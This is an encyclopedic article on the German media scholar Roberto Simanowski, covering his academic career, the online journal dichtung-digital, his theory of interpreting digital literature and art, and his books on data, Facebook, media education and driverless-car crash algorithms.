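# Roberto Simanowski: from literary studies to a media philosophy of AI

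## University career and the journal dichtung-digital

Roberto Simanowski (born 1963) is a German literary and media scholar who writes about how computers change reading, writing and public life, and recently about artificial intelligence. His 2025 book, *Sprachmaschinen* ("Language Machines"), takes its title from his own term for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Roberto Simanowski*, his speaker page for the Cologne philosophy festival phil.cologne, describes him as a "cultural scholar and media philosopher" and credits him with more than fifteen books. An earlier book won the Tractatus prize for philosophical essays in 2020, and *Sprachmaschinen* was shortlisted for the German Non-Fiction Prize in 2026. Simanowski trained in literature and history, and he approached language models through the text they produce. By the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022,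 he had spent more than twenty years interpreting writing that depends on a computer.

Two terms, digital literature and media philosophy, recur throughout his work. Digital literature is writing that needs the computer as its medium and would lose something essential in print, so a printed novel scanned and put on a website does not qualify. In *Facebook ist nicht das Tagebuch des 21. Jahrhunderts*, an interview with the Luxembourg magazine *forum*, Simanowski (2018) gave the example of a word that changes or vanishes when the reader clicks on it. Media philosophy is the study of how a medium shapes what its users can think, say and take as true. Its most quoted sentence, "the medium is the message", comes from the Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan. Simanowski cited it twice in *How much can one argue within a couple of seconds?*, a 2020 email interview with Marques and Portela, two scholars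 at the University of Coimbra. He also cited McLuhan's warning that any medium can impose its own assumptions on people who are not on their guard.

### From Jena to Hong Kong

Simanowski studied German literature and history at the University of Jena and received his doctorate there in 1996. His thesis examined mass culture around 1800 through the example of Christian August Vulpius, a popular novelist best known for the robber romance *Rinaldo Rinaldini*. It was published in 1998 as *Die Verwaltung des Abenteuers* ("The Administration of Adventure"). He later linked this subject to digital media in a note to *Teaching Digital Literature*, a 2010 chapter on university teaching. There he points out that literature is also a mass medium, and that its use for mere distraction disappointed and angered Enlightenment thinkers at the end of the eighteenth century. Before he turned to the internet,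 he had studied a period when people complained that a popular new medium was spoiling its audience.

In 1997 Simanowski took a research post at the University of Göttingen. According to City University of Hong Kong, where he later worked, his work in these years also led to two edited volumes, one on nationalism in German literature and one on the literary salon in Europe. From 1998 to 2000 he was at Harvard on a stipend from Germany's Humboldt Foundation, with a project on a new subject, cyberspace and literature. He did not drop his older interests at once. An early list of his writings, the University of Pennsylvania's *Roberto Simanowski*, includes essays on Thomas Brussig's comic novel about East Germany and on Christa Wolf's *Medea* as well as pieces on kinetic poetry and online fakes.

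After Harvard he spent 2001 and 2002 as a visiting scholar at the University of Washington in Seattle. He then returned to Jena, where he had studied literature, as a guest professor of media studies for 2002/03. His biography in Public History Weekly, an online history journal on whose advisory board he sat, gives the field more fully as media studies and the cultural theory of digital media.

His longest post was at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, where he taught German literature and digital aesthetics from 2003 to 2010. Brown's *Eleven new faculty to join arts and humanities departments this fall* (2003) lists him under German studies. Short biographies, including some on university websites, tend to describe this and every later post as a professorship, which is true in the loose American sense but doesn't show his rank. The Media Art History entry, which dates from his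 time at Brown, gives his title as "Assistant Professor", the most junior professorial rank in the United States. The biography accompanying his paper *When Literature goes Multimedia* gives the same title for all seven years.

Brown was a good place for the subject. The novelist Robert Coover and the digital poet John Cayley taught writing for digital media in its Literary Arts department. In 2002, the year before Simanowski arrived, the German department proposed a graduate programme called "German Texts in the Age of Digital Media" and even welcomed the prospect of a Brown without separate departments. In his 2010 chapter, Simanowski uses the case to explain why departments lose interest in such plans. A department hopes that courses on the newest literature will draw students, but those who come are from computer science, media and performance studies. They speak no German and do not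 intend to major in it, so they add little to the department's enrolment. The rules on course credit are a further obstacle, and the department returns to teaching the canon. Simanowski describes this as a general pattern and names Brown as an example, so it is hard to know how much of it happened to his own courses.

Cooperation did work with the University of Siegen in western Germany, where a research group on literature in computer networks had grown out of a department of literary and media studies. The two universities ran a joint course, described in ELMCIP, a database of electronic literature. Five groups of students each took one topic, such as installations or digital photography, and one work to read closely. They discussed it in an online forum during the semester, attended ordinary classes at their own universities, and met by video conference at the end.

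Simanowski also completed his habilitation at Siegen. This is the traditional route to a professorship in German-speaking universities, and it requires a second thesis, larger than the doctoral one, that qualifies its author to represent a subject independently in research and teaching. The faculty's register, University of Siegen's *Habilitation at the Faculty of Arts and Humanities*, lists Simanowski under 2011 with a thesis on text machines, kinetic poetry and interactive installations. Universität Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Roberto Simanowski (SP3)* records that his doctorate is in literature and his habilitation is in media studies.

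By then he had left Brown for the University of Basel, where he taught media studies from 2010 to 2013. According to Public History Weekly, he was an Extraordinarius, a professor ranking below a full chair. The University of Basel's page *Dr. habil. Roberto Simanowski* is still online, but it now lists him as a lecturer in Ibero-Romance studies.

From 2014 to 2017, Simanowski was professor of digital media studies and digital humanities at City University of Hong Kong, in both the English department and the School of Creative Media. Digital humanities usually means using computers as a research method, for instance to count patterns across thousands of novels. In the *forum* interview, he argued that the humanities must also study digital media, and that this takes more scholars rather than more computers. While in Hong Kong, he was writing a book on media literacy, by which he means the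 ability both to use media and to ask how media affect their users.

Since 2018 he has lived as a freelance writer in Berlin and Rio de Janeiro. His outlets include the weekly *Die Zeit*, the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and the radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, according to a press biography from the agency SI Kommunikation. He has held visiting fellowships since 2018, but no further professorship.

Simanowski moved from German studies towards media studies partly for an institutional reason, which he explained in 2010. Universities organise literary study by national language. Digital literature fits this arrangement badly because German authors write much of theirs in English, and because images, sound and programming often matter as much as words. He quotes with approval the French scholar Alexandra Saemmer's conclusion that the subject could have a place anywhere and has one nowhere, and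 adds that many scholars think it fits better in media studies. In the late 1990s, however, even media studies was barely ready for it, and people who worked on digital literature had to find each other by other means.

### The journal

Simanowski started *dichtung-digital* in June 1999, while he was at Harvard. The name plays on *Dichtung*, the German word for poetry and imaginative writing. The best clue to his aims for the journal is *German Digital Literature* (Simanowski, 2000), a long article he published there the following winter. It grew out of talks at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Goethe-Institut in Boston, in which he set out to introduce digital literature to newcomers, present German examples of its main types, and discuss how each one used the technology to tell a story. The journal could do the same for readers well beyond Boston, in German and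 in English.

Simanowski at first ran *dichtung-digital* almost alone. Texas A&M University Libraries' *Dichtung-digital*, a catalogue record from 2003, lists him as the publisher. In later records, the place of publication changes with his jobs, from Cambridge in 2000 to Providence in 2004 and then Basel. He wrote many of the early pieces and conducted many of the interviews. Each issue came with a newsletter and abstracts, and a running index covered all contributions and contributors.

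At first, dichtung-digital appeared about once a month, and its ninth issue came out in February 2000. From 2001 it appeared every two months. According to the Electronic Literature Directory, it had published 36 issues by 2007, with about ten contributions in each. Only eight more followed before the journal ended in 2014, bringing the total to 44 issues and about 450 contributions by more than 100 scholars and artists from 20 countries.

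Many of the contributors were, or became, leading names in the field. ELMCIP's sample of articles from *Dichtung Digital* includes a 2000 piece by the narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan on narrative as a puzzle and a 2003 piece by Cayley on program code and the inner life of characters. Nick Montfort and Emily Short, who both write interactive fiction, contributed a history of that genre's communities in 2012. In the same year, Philippe Bootz, a French poet and programmer, wrote about the line from Oulipo, the Paris group that composed literature under formal rules, to a later movement in digital poetry. The journal published both artists and critics, and quite often a contributor was both.

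Two interviews four years apart suggest how the subject changed. In *Hypertext in Spain*, Simanowski (2000) talked to Susana Pajares Tosca, who had reviewed a work by the American novelist Michael Joyce for the journal the year before. They discussed hypertext, writing in separate blocks that the reader moves between by following links, which was what most people then meant by literature on the internet. In *Digital Literature*, Simanowski (2004) spoke with Noah Wardrip-Fruin, an American writer and programmer then at Brown, whose work the Guggenheim Museum in New York had included in a programme three years earlier. They discussed text that disappears, text that responds, text that a user plays like an instrument, and games made of words. Links are less prominent in this interview, which is mostly about how software controls what words do.

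The journal's subtitle shifted in the same direction. When the Texas librarians copied the title from the website's source code in March 2003, the subtitle still listed literary terms such as hyperfiction, net literature, hypermedia and interfiction. The archive today files the whole run under the broader subtitle "journal for the art and culture of digital media". Simanowski explained the change in his own interests to *forum*, saying that he had begun, as a literary scholar, with literature on the internet and then noticed how much of interest was going on in digital art generally. Near the end of the journal's run, his plans for it moved further from literature. NT2's *Simanowski, Roberto*, a biography from his Hong Kong years, describes him as editing special issues on media literacy and on digital media studies.

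An online journal suited this field partly because the works under discussion were themselves on the web, mostly free, and critics could link directly to them. A print journal could show only a still picture of a poem that depended on movement. It would also have needed a publisher willing to finance a journal for a small, bilingual readership spread over many countries and several disciplines.

Speed was another advantage, but it led to mistakes. In August 2004, Wardrip-Fruin announced his interview in a group blog post, Grand Text Auto's *Interview at Dichtung Digital* (2004). He praised the new issue but complained that a review in it got many simple facts wrong, beginning with a misspelt name in the first line. By noon the next day, a reader had found that the journal's link to the review was broken and had posted the right address. Wardrip-Fruin was hardly neutral, since he had edited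 the book under review. Still, the misspelt name and broken link suggest that nobody had checked the issue very carefully. The journal had more formal checks by its last years. University of Copenhagen's *Dichtung-Digital (Journal)* lists one of the university's researchers as a continuing referee of research articles from August 2013. It is unclear whether the earlier issues had outside referees.

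According to Marques and Portela, the journal's 44 issues let a reader follow the growth of a critical vocabulary for digital art and literature, and of an international network of people using it. Simanowski's own assessment is more sober. In a 2010 chapter, eleven years after the first issue, he passes on a complaint from Karin Wenz, who taught the subject at Maastricht, that students could find hardly any thorough interpretations of digital works to test their own against. He agrees that the field still lacked settled criteria for judging quality. The two assessments are compatible, since a field can have plenty of terms and theories but few close readings of particular works. Simanowski's books on digital art tried to remedy that scarcity.

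The journal stopped publishing in 2014, the year Simanowski moved to Hong Kong and published *Data Love*, his first book on the politics of data. Its contents, including the short editorials, remain available at media/rep/, an open-access repository for media studies at the University of Marburg, as PDF files with page numbers and permanent identifiers. The record for the two-page *Editorial* (Simanowski, 2004) carries a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they name the author and pass it on under the same terms.

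## How he interpreted digital literature and art

In 1999 Simanowski published a four-page article, *Towards an Aesthetics of Digital Literature*, in the first issue of *dichtung-digital*. The same year he wrote *Towards a Poetics of Hyperfiction*, a short position paper on fiction in hypertext form. It divided people into those who write hyperfiction, those who read it, those who ignore it and those who read it in order to review it. He placed himself in the last group and conceded that writers working in so new a form might not welcome critics. In *Digital Art and Meaning* (2011) he argued that close readings were scarce partly because debating theory is less risky. An interpretation of a particular work may turn out to be absurd, whereas readers can simply accept a theory or leave it.

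### What counts as digital literature

Simanowski refined his definition of digital literature in the introduction to *Interfictions. Vom Schreiben im Netz* ("On Writing on the Net", 2002). He wrote that a work needs the computer if it has at least one of three features: interactivity, intermediality or staging. He calls a story that Stephen King sold online in 2000 digitised literature because it used the internet only for delivery.

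This test rules out much of what was then called internet literature. The German writer Rainald Goetz kept a public online diary, *Abfall für alle* ("Rubbish for Everyone"), which the publisher Suhrkamp later printed as a book. In Simanowski's view, the diary lost nothing in print. He grants that writing in public on a website affects the text and may interest a sociologist of literature, but he finds no new form of expression in it. E-books fail the test for the same reason, even with a search function and electronic bookmarks. At the Frankfurt Book Fair in 2000, Microsoft offered $100,000 for the best e-book. One prizewinner, E. M. Schorb, had been entered by his publisher and did not know how an e-book worked.

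An obvious objection is that these things don't need a computer, since print can do them too. Baroque poets wrote poems whose parts the reader could recombine, and in the 1980s Milorad Pavić published a novel in the form of a dictionary. Simanowski replies that such works are experiments at the edge of print but the rule in digital media. This is sensible, but without saying so, he has replaced the test of whether a work needs the computer with the weaker test of whether it is typical of the computer.

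The weakness shows in his 2011 discussion of Antoine Bardou-Jacquet's music video *The Child* (1999). A couple race through Manhattan to a maternity ward, and everything on screen is made of words. The husband is a column of terms such as "blackhair" and "bigglasses", one of which changes to "anxiousface" when the woman cries out that the baby is coming. Simanowski admires the video and interprets it at length. He then excludes it from the category because it is a film clip for cinemas, but almost at once adds that including it would be expedient. By the end of the chapter, he recommends using such categories sparingly and provisionally.

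### Three features

Interactivity means that the recipient helps to construct the work. The recipient may react to software, as a hypertext reader does when choosing a link, or to other people through software. In the *Assoziations-Blaster*, which Alvar Freude and Dragan Espenschied started in 1999, readers write the texts. The program links words in one text to other texts that contain them, so nobody plans the connections between contributors.

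Intermediality joins word, image and sound in a single concept instead of setting them side by side. Simanowski discusses *Yatoo* (2001), by the Austrian artists Ursula Hentschläger and Zelko Wiener, which opens with a star on a dark screen and no text. When the mouse touches the star, it breaks into fragments, and each fragment plays a spoken word. Only a reader who touches the star's corners in the right order hears whole sentences. The reader needs the image to reach the text, which exists only as sound. Film has combined word, image and sound for a century, so intermediality alone can't show that a work needs a computer, but the interactivity of *Yatoo* does.

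Staging, *Inszenierung* in German, is the least familiar of the three. Hidden code controls when the words enter, how they move and when they leave, as if they were actors. The collaborative project *23:40* assigns each of its texts to one of the 1,440 minutes of an imaginary day and shows it only during that minute. Urs Schreiber's *Das Epos der Maschine* ("The Epic of the Machine", 2000) makes the performance depend on the reader. Words that question technology form a question mark on the screen, while the word *Wahrheit*, "truth", stands still. If the reader clicks on it, the other words disappear behind it. When the reader moves the mouse, they come back and follow "truth" wherever it goes. Simanowski takes this to mean that a question, once raised, can be suppressed but not erased.

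Simanowski considers hidden code important only for what it does on the screen or in the room. Every text on a computer consists of code, even a scanned novel. He writes that "digital literature is only digital if it is not only digital". In semiotics, the study of signs, all literature is already digital because letters are separate units that combine into words. Writing that really uses the computer therefore has to add something not made of such units, such as an image, a sound or a movement.

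A work with enough images and movement may no longer be literature. Earlier theorists proposed measuring whether words outweighed pictures, but Simanowski questions whether to measure the space words take up on the screen or the attention they attract. He instead classifies a work as literature if people read its words, and as art if they only look at the words or play with them. *Listening Post* (2000–2001), by Mark Hansen and Ben Rubin, shows scraps of live internet chat on 231 small screens. A visitor standing close can read the messages, but from the back of the room they merge into a flickering curtain, so the work changes from literature into visual art as the visitor walks away.

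### The case for interpretation

*Digital Art and Meaning* consists mostly of interpretations of this kind. A German counterpart followed, *Textmaschinen, Kinetische Poesie, Interaktive Installationen*, whose title lists the same three subjects as his habilitation thesis. In the book's subtitle, Simanowski calls for a hermeneutics of digital art, meaning a theory and practice of interpreting it. He uses the term digital hermeneutics for interpreting works whose meaning also lies in links, motion, code and the user's actions.

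He was writing against an influential distrust of interpretation in the theory of art. Susan Sontag complained in 1964 that critics tame a work by reducing it to its content. For her, the most striking moment in Ingmar Bergman's film *The Silence* is when a tank rumbles down an empty street at night, and a viewer who explains the tank as a phallic symbol has failed to respond to what is on the screen. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard wanted a theatre in which a clenched fist no longer stands for a toothache. The literary scholar Hans Ulrich Gumbrecht pointed to an Argentine convention of not dancing to a tango that has lyrics, because attention to the words would keep dancers from giving in to the rhythm. He argues that meaning, however skilled the interpreter, crowds out presence, the intense contact with a thing that is simply there.

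These theorists rarely discussed digital media, but Simanowski saw that interactive installations suit their argument almost perfectly. In David Rokeby's *Very Nervous System* (1986–90), visitors' movements change the sound in the room, and visitors naturally respond by moving about and listening. The British artist Roy Ascott concluded that if meaning arises between the observer and the system, nobody needs what he called "the industry of criticism and exegesis".

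Simanowski's best reply is that an artist designed the interaction, deciding in advance what visitors can do and what will happen when they do it, so a critic can ask why the artist chose those rules. Scott Snibbe's *Deep Walls* (2003), for example, records visitors' shadows and replays them in sixteen small rectangles. Playing with one's shadow is fun, but Simanowski argues that it becomes moving once visitors realise that sixteen new recordings will erase their own, and this realisation is not part of the bodily experience, though that experience is real.

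Simanowski also defends interpretation on political grounds. Its opponents suspect it of seeking control, but he answers that only another interpretation can weaken the hold of an existing one. He also distrusts a theory that recommends more sensations when shops and casinos already sell them, even with slot machines that smell of chocolate. This second argument is weaker, because marketing's abuse of the senses does not discredit appeals to them in art, and Simanowski concedes that the two are different. He doesn't ask people to give up sensory pleasure, but thinks they should also interpret the work, just as people dancing the tango should at some point listen to the lyrics.

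Digital hermeneutics extends the meaning of old terms. Two words that move in the same way can rhyme, for example, even if they sound nothing alike. Interpreters must also consider whether an effect that looks meaningful is a technical workaround, which readers of print rarely need to do. Fog in a computer game may be there to save memory rather than to suggest a mood, as it does in a painting. In Bill Seaman's *Exchange Fields* (2000), visitors hold part of the body still to start a video of a dance that features that part. The video starts late, which seems to stress that an image is replacing the visitor's body, but Seaman explained that he had not intended the delay.

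Reviewers agreed that the book takes sides. Funkhouser's review, also titled *Digital Art and Meaning*, describes it as a polemic for close reading that resists the method's more absolutist implications. Simanowski thanks Funkhouser in the book's preface. Yra van Dijk's *In Defense of Meaning* (2012) praised the clarity and consistency of the arguments and recommended the book as a guide for university courses. But she was surprised that someone so well versed in post-structuralist theory should believe in a "deeper meaning" beneath the surface, since Jacques Derrida and others had attacked this hierarchy. She also noted that Simanowski explains why an author's intentions are a problematic source of meaning, yet sometimes consults them. Her criticism of the phrase "deeper meaning" is fair, but Simanowski's position is looser than the phrase suggests. He wants no single interpretation to end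 the process, and would accept the phallic reading of the tank as long as it allows other readings.

### An example: Bit.Fall

Julius Popp's installation *Bit.Fall* writes words in falling water. According to Science Gallery Dublin's *BIT.FALL*, a program uses a statistical algorithm to select relevant terms from current internet news and sends them to a control unit, which releases hundreds of drops at exact intervals. At the Artefact festival, the drops came from magnetic valves spread across eight metres, and a computer synchronised them so that each drop formed one dot of a word. As Edith-Russ-Haus for Media Art's *julius popp selected words* describes it, each word is legible for a fraction of a second, then dissolves as the water falls, and the next one forms.

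This description explains how the machine works and why it impresses people, but it would hardly change if the valves spelled out different words. Interpretation starts by asking why these words appear in this material, as Simanowski did briefly in his 2018 interview with *forum*. He says that writing with water can do something ordinary text cannot. The words come from headlines, and news goes stale so fast that on WhatsApp an hour-old message is already old. The words vanish as the water falls, just as the news they come from soon becomes outdated. If Popp had used the Ten Commandments instead, the valves, the timing and the beauty of the falling drops would be the same, but the water would contradict a text that is meant to last. The technique therefore can't supply the meaning by itself.

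The interpretation is not difficult, and the exhibitors had arrived at something similar. Both the Artefact festival and Science Gallery Dublin call the work a metaphor for the flow of information. Sontag might have objected that "news is fleeting" reduces a wall of falling words to something much smaller. Simanowski's method does allow a critic to go further, for instance by noting that an algorithm selects the words, where a newspaper would have an editor. A critic could also note that the words appear without their sentences, so visitors can tell what the news is about but not what has happened.

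### Authors, readers and programs

The text of *Bit.Fall* has no author in the usual sense, because journalists wrote the headlines, a program picked the words and Popp built the apparatus. Simanowski repeatedly encountered this problem. In the 1990s some theorists claimed that hypertext brought about the "death of the author" because readers chose their own path. He thinks they misread the theory they cited. Readers gain real authority only in collaborative projects, where they do the writing themselves, and he suggests that one might then speak of the death of the reader instead.

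When a program produces a text, Simanowski looks for the people behind it. Simon Biggs's *Great Wall of China* (1996) generates nonsensical sentences from a Franz Kafka story, and Simanowski divides the authorship between Biggs and Kafka. The people behind the text are harder to identify in Eduardo Kac's *Genesis* (1999). Kac took the biblical sentence that gives man dominion over every living thing, translated it into Morse code and then into the four letters of DNA, and put the resulting gene into bacteria. Visitors, some of them online, could switch on an ultraviolet light that made the bacteria glow and mutate faster. When Kac translated the gene back, the sentence began "Let aan have dominion". No one had intended the "aan", but Simanowski still interprets it as showing that when people exercise their dominion over the bacteria, they garble the sentence that granted it.

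He can do this because Kac set up the experiment and chose the sentence. The book is based on the belief that a digital work is primarily an act of creative expression, not a mere product of technology or chance. Van Dijk contrasts this with the view of N. Katherine Hayles, a pioneer of the field, who locates agency somewhere between human and machine, whereas Simanowski seems to allow the machine none. His approach works for *Genesis* and *Bit.Fall*, where an artist set up the chance process. It is less useful for a program such as James Meehan's *Tale-Spin* (1981), which makes up stories without drawing on an existing text such as Kafka's or the Bible. Simanowski asks what message a text can have without a real sender, and what the point of reading is if the reader no longer encounters an author's particular view. He then says he does not want to get too absorbed in this discussion and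 turns to Kac's bacteria.

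## Books on data, social media and algorithmic decisions

In February 2018, Simanowski told *forum* that the cultural side of new media had shaped his research for the past five years. The change therefore dates to about 2013, the year the IT specialist Edward Snowden revealed how much telephone and internet traffic the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting. Even before then, Simanowski had found some digital art strongly political. He also kept asking what a form of writing does to the people who use it, but now he asked it about Facebook posts and search terms instead of animated poems.

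### Why people give their data away

In *Data Love*, published in German in 2014 and in English in 2016, Simanowski was less troubled by the NSA's spying than by the apparent helplessness of politicians and the indifference of most people. Even many opponents of surveillance did nothing about it, saying they had nothing to hide.

Simanowski argues that people give up their data mainly because they get something in return. In *The Seduction and Betrayal of Digital Technologies*, a question-and-answer piece for his American publisher, Columbia University Press, he mentions lower prices, free services and the narcissistic thrill of sharing on Facebook. He says people are eager for a refrigerator that communicates with the supermarket, even though they know such devices are ideal for data miners. They also collect data themselves, for instance when they look up friends and possible spouses. He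 traces these motives to the Enlightenment wish to measure everything. The naturalist Alexander von Humboldt felt that a hill of unknown height was an insult to the intelligence, Freud extended the search to the inner life, and Simanowski sees society as the obvious next thing to measure.

Simanowski calls the claim to have nothing to hide immoral because people who make it side with whatever norms prevail. A newscast at the time of the affair showed two men marrying in a Protestant church. A few decades earlier they would have had something to hide, though they would have done nothing wrong. He also recalls the Germans who did not conceal their Jewish ancestry because they did not know this would lead to their deaths. He calls the claim naive as well, because analysts can learn more from data than people knowingly disclose. In a much-repeated story, the retailer Target sent a girl advertisements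 for baby products because her purchases matched those of pregnant women. Her father complained, then learned that she was pregnant.

From this he derives a duty for citizens to protect the right to anonymity by practising it, so that nobody becomes a suspect merely for switching off their GPS. He acknowledges that this is very hard, because apps offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and people who always refuse must ask themselves why they own a smartphone. In the *forum* interview, Simanowski adds that refusing doesn't fully protect them either, since they can still be profiled using other people's data.

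Simanowski doesn't expect politicians to solve the problem. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov argued that consumerism and surveillance dominate the internet because they dominate modern society. Simanowski agrees but thinks Morozov overlooks how much he is asking of the state. Companies now seek efficiency in consumption as well as in work by sorting customers and tailoring offers to them. A government that wanted to stop this would have to educate its citizens to want something else. He concludes that big data is a historical and philosophical problem.

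Matthew Paskins objects to this step in *Simanowski, Roberto, Data Love*, a review for the British Society for Literature and Science. He finds the book full of insights but needlessly abstract, "as though the world contained Google and Adorno, with little in between". Simanowski draws on the German philosopher Theodor W. Adorno's criticism of the culture industry. Paskins gives the example of journalism, where Simanowski complains that counting clicks makes editors serve the majority, but ignores advertising revenue and the subscription services and mailing lists that still support minority interests. The objection is a good one. If sites chase clicks partly because advertisers pay for them, a different source of income could change what they publish without any need to re-educate the public first.

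### Facebook posts as autobiography

Two years later, in *Facebook-Gesellschaft* ("Facebook Society", 2016), Simanowski explained constant sharing as a flight from solitude, in which people hand their experiences over to the network to avoid facing them alone. He no longer attributed it to narcissism, at least not in the sense of self-assertion.

The book's best-known argument is about how people describe themselves. A diarist looks back on what has happened, selects from it and tries to make sense of it. People who post on Facebook react to the moment, often with a photograph that saves them from looking for words, and may not remember the post three days later. Simanowski calls the first kind of self-description narrative and the second episodic. He compares posts to photographs because both record the world without reflecting on it. Facebook still assembles the posts into something like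 a life story. Since the users never connected the episodes, he concludes that the network and its algorithms are the real narrators of these "autobiographies". He calls the resulting self-portrait posthuman and pointillist, the latter after the painters who built pictures from separate dots.

The scholar Emma Maguire, reviewing the English translation, *Facebook Society*, calls it a "passionate disavowal" of digital social life, though a sophisticated one. Simanowski was milder in conversation with *forum*. He said that the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman had described the episodic self long before Facebook existed, and that social networks only reinforce it. He added that living in the moment can even be a relief from the pressure to turn one's life into a coherent story. He prefers narrative, but "probably for aesthetic reasons". This is a large concession, because if the preference is a matter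 of taste, the loss of narrative is not in itself a reason for other people to worry.

The book's political argument gives him a stronger reason to worry. Social networks offer community through sharing, and he doubts that this prepares anyone for disagreement. He told *forum* that the like button trains people to sort the world into two piles without giving reasons, and that this habit has bad political effects even when they acquire it on harmless subjects. His interviewer objected that people also hold long and serious debates on social media. Simanowski agreed that real exchanges are more complex and limited his claim to the button. He proposes poetry as a remedy, because readers who argue over a single word in a Rilke poem learn that several interpretations are possible. He expects this to do more against populism in the long run than fact-checking, which he thinks does not work on committed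 populists. He offers no evidence for either claim. He also admits that some poetry is simple propaganda, so the remedy depends on the choice of poems.

Amy Ione, in Leonardo's *Review of Facebook Society*, thought that Simanowski had paid too little attention to Facebook's business of selling data, and wanted a comparison with services she finds more valuable, such as Wikipedia. She had deleted her own account in 2018 after learning that Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of an estimated 87 million users, and she disputed his assumption that hardly anyone escapes Facebook society. Simanowski can partly answer this, because he uses the term for a change in social life that affects even people who rarely use such platforms. But the users who left after the scandal are evidence against his view that the platform produces users who no longer mind what it does with their data.

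### Schools and universities

Simanowski's *Stumme Medien* ("Silent Media", 2018) is about schools' failure to teach pupils to notice how social media may change them. Its subtitle refers to the disappearance of computers from education and society, although schools were buying more of them at the time. Claus Tully, reviewing the book in *Rezension* (2019), takes this to mean that people lose sight of computers because they are everywhere.

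Simanowski accuses schools of preparing pupils for the needs of industry. He wants media literacy to include an understanding of what media do to knowledge, memory and attention, and recommends cooperative learning and letting pupils organise their own material. In an English essay from the same year, he compares one kind of teacher to a traffic policeman, who makes sure everyone uses the road correctly, and another to a detective, who investigates what has happened. In *Digitale Revolution und Bildung*, Simanowski (2021) later argued more bluntly that pupils need less education "with" digital media and more "about" and even "against" them.

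Tully agrees that people should understand how technology shapes their lives, but insists that pupils also need practical skills, such as changing their privacy settings and manipulating a picture in Photoshop. The Photoshop example is a good reply to Simanowski, because someone who has altered a photograph understands better why photographs can't simply be trusted. Simanowski also draws on the philosopher Ernst Cassirer to argue that technology is not part of culture in the way that art and law are. Tully doubts this, and leaves open whether schools are as ignorant and opportunistic as Simanowski says.

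In Simanowski's opinion, the digital humanities were a similar problem in universities. He wrote about them at length with Luciana Gattass while he held a Hong Kong professorship with "digital humanities" in its title. Their article, *Debates in the Digital Humanities formerly known as Humanities Computing* (Simanowski and Gattass, 2017), reviews two collections with 99 contributions in total. They repeat the story that the name began as marketing in 2004, when the editors of a handbook on "humanities computing" wanted a more appealing title. The new title made a set of techniques sound like a new kind of scholarship.

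Simanowski and Gattass mainly complain that scholars use digital technology without examining it. In one of the collections, an official who funded such research in the United States explained how digital media had changed access to music, its production and its consumption. He then described the same three changes among scholars, who digitise their sources, publish online and read on screens. Simanowski and Gattass object only that these scholars are imitating the change when they should be studying it. They also think it would not help to ask experts on Victorian novels to comment on Facebook, since that is not their subject.

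Simanowski and Gattass's second complaint concerns ambiguity. They follow the philosopher Odo Marquard, who thought that the humanities serve peace by multiplying interpretations, because people have killed one another over the right reading of a book. A computer, by contrast, can't count anything until its categories are settled. They therefore reject the comparison of text-analysis software with a library, because an algorithm provides a particular reading of texts rather than the texts themselves. This applies the defence of interpretation in Simanowski's digital hermeneutics to a new target. The two reviewers do not reject counting, however. They welcome several essays in the second collection that examine the assumptions built into the software, and Simanowski told *forum* that computer analysis can be interesting when it leads to new close readings.

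His other books from these years are *Digital Humanities and Digital Media* (2016), a volume of interviews; *Abfall* ("Waste", 2017), an alternative ABC of new media; and *Sozialmaschine Facebook* ("The Social Machine Facebook", 2019), a dialogue with Ramón Reichert.

### The driverless car

A death algorithm is a rule, programmed in advance, that decides whom a driverless car endangers when a crash is unavoidable. Two of Simanowski's books have the term in their titles. *The death algorithm and other digital dilemmas* (Simanowski, 2018) collects seven essays in English translation, on subjects such as smartphone addiction and the taxi service Uber. Only the last is about driverless cars. *Todesalgorithmus*, published in Vienna in 2020, is a single long essay in German that begins with the driverless car and ends with government by machines. The American review magazine CHOICE listed the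 English collection among its Outstanding Academic Titles for 2019, and the German essay won the Tractatus prize.

In an example from the English collection, a driverless car can no longer stop in time. It can hit a group of pedestrians, hit a mother and her child, or drive into a brick wall and endanger its passengers. A human driver would have perhaps a second and would act on reflex. Hardly anyone would say that a driver who hit the mother had judged her life to be worth less than the pedestrians' lives. Simanowski (2020) points out in *Todesalgorithmus* that with a driverless car the decision can no longer be spontaneous. Someone has to make it beforehand, at a desk and in no danger, and every car with the same software will follow it. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by Algorithm?"), the law professor Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) likewise stresses that automated driving for the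 first time lets people regulate the course of such an accident in advance. She therefore tests possible rules against fundamental rights, above all human dignity.

The obvious rule is to save as many people as possible, which is utilitarian reasoning because it judges an action by its total consequences. By this rule, a car carrying one person should hit the wall, but a car carrying a family of four should perhaps hit the mother and child. A utilitarian might also count the years of life ahead of each victim and spare a child before several pensioners. The opposing tradition, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, holds that nobody may weigh a human being's dignity against anything else, including the dignity of a larger number of people. German law follows this tradition. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner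 to save people on the ground.

According to Manuel Portela's review *Ethicizing algorithms* (2019), Simanowski treats the death algorithm, a rule for selecting victims in a driverless car crash, as a symptom of utilitarian social engineering that contradicts established legal and ethical principles. In his 2020 book, Simanowski writes that any choice between the child and the pensioners breaks the ban on offsetting lives, which applies in Germany and many other countries. He also argues from total consequences that it would be morally irresponsible not to introduce driverless cars, because they never get tired or drunk and will reduce accidents. These views are compatible because safer cars can save lives without anyone selecting the victims, as a crash rule does.

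The claim that every possible rule breaks the ban is harder to accept. A car could brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, no matter who is in front of it. Whoever adopted this rule would know that it would sometimes kill five people where swerving would have killed one, but the rule doesn't compare one person's life with another's.

The word "programmed" is also a problem. Simanowski begins the 2020 book with SpamAssassin, an early junk email filter, because software first learned to sort wanted from unwanted things by removing rubbish. He calls the death algorithm its younger brother. If cars learn from examples in the same way, their makers may never write a rule about mothers and children. The moral question remains, because the makers would still have to choose the examples and decide which mistakes count as serious. But outsiders would find it much harder to see how the makers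 had answered it.

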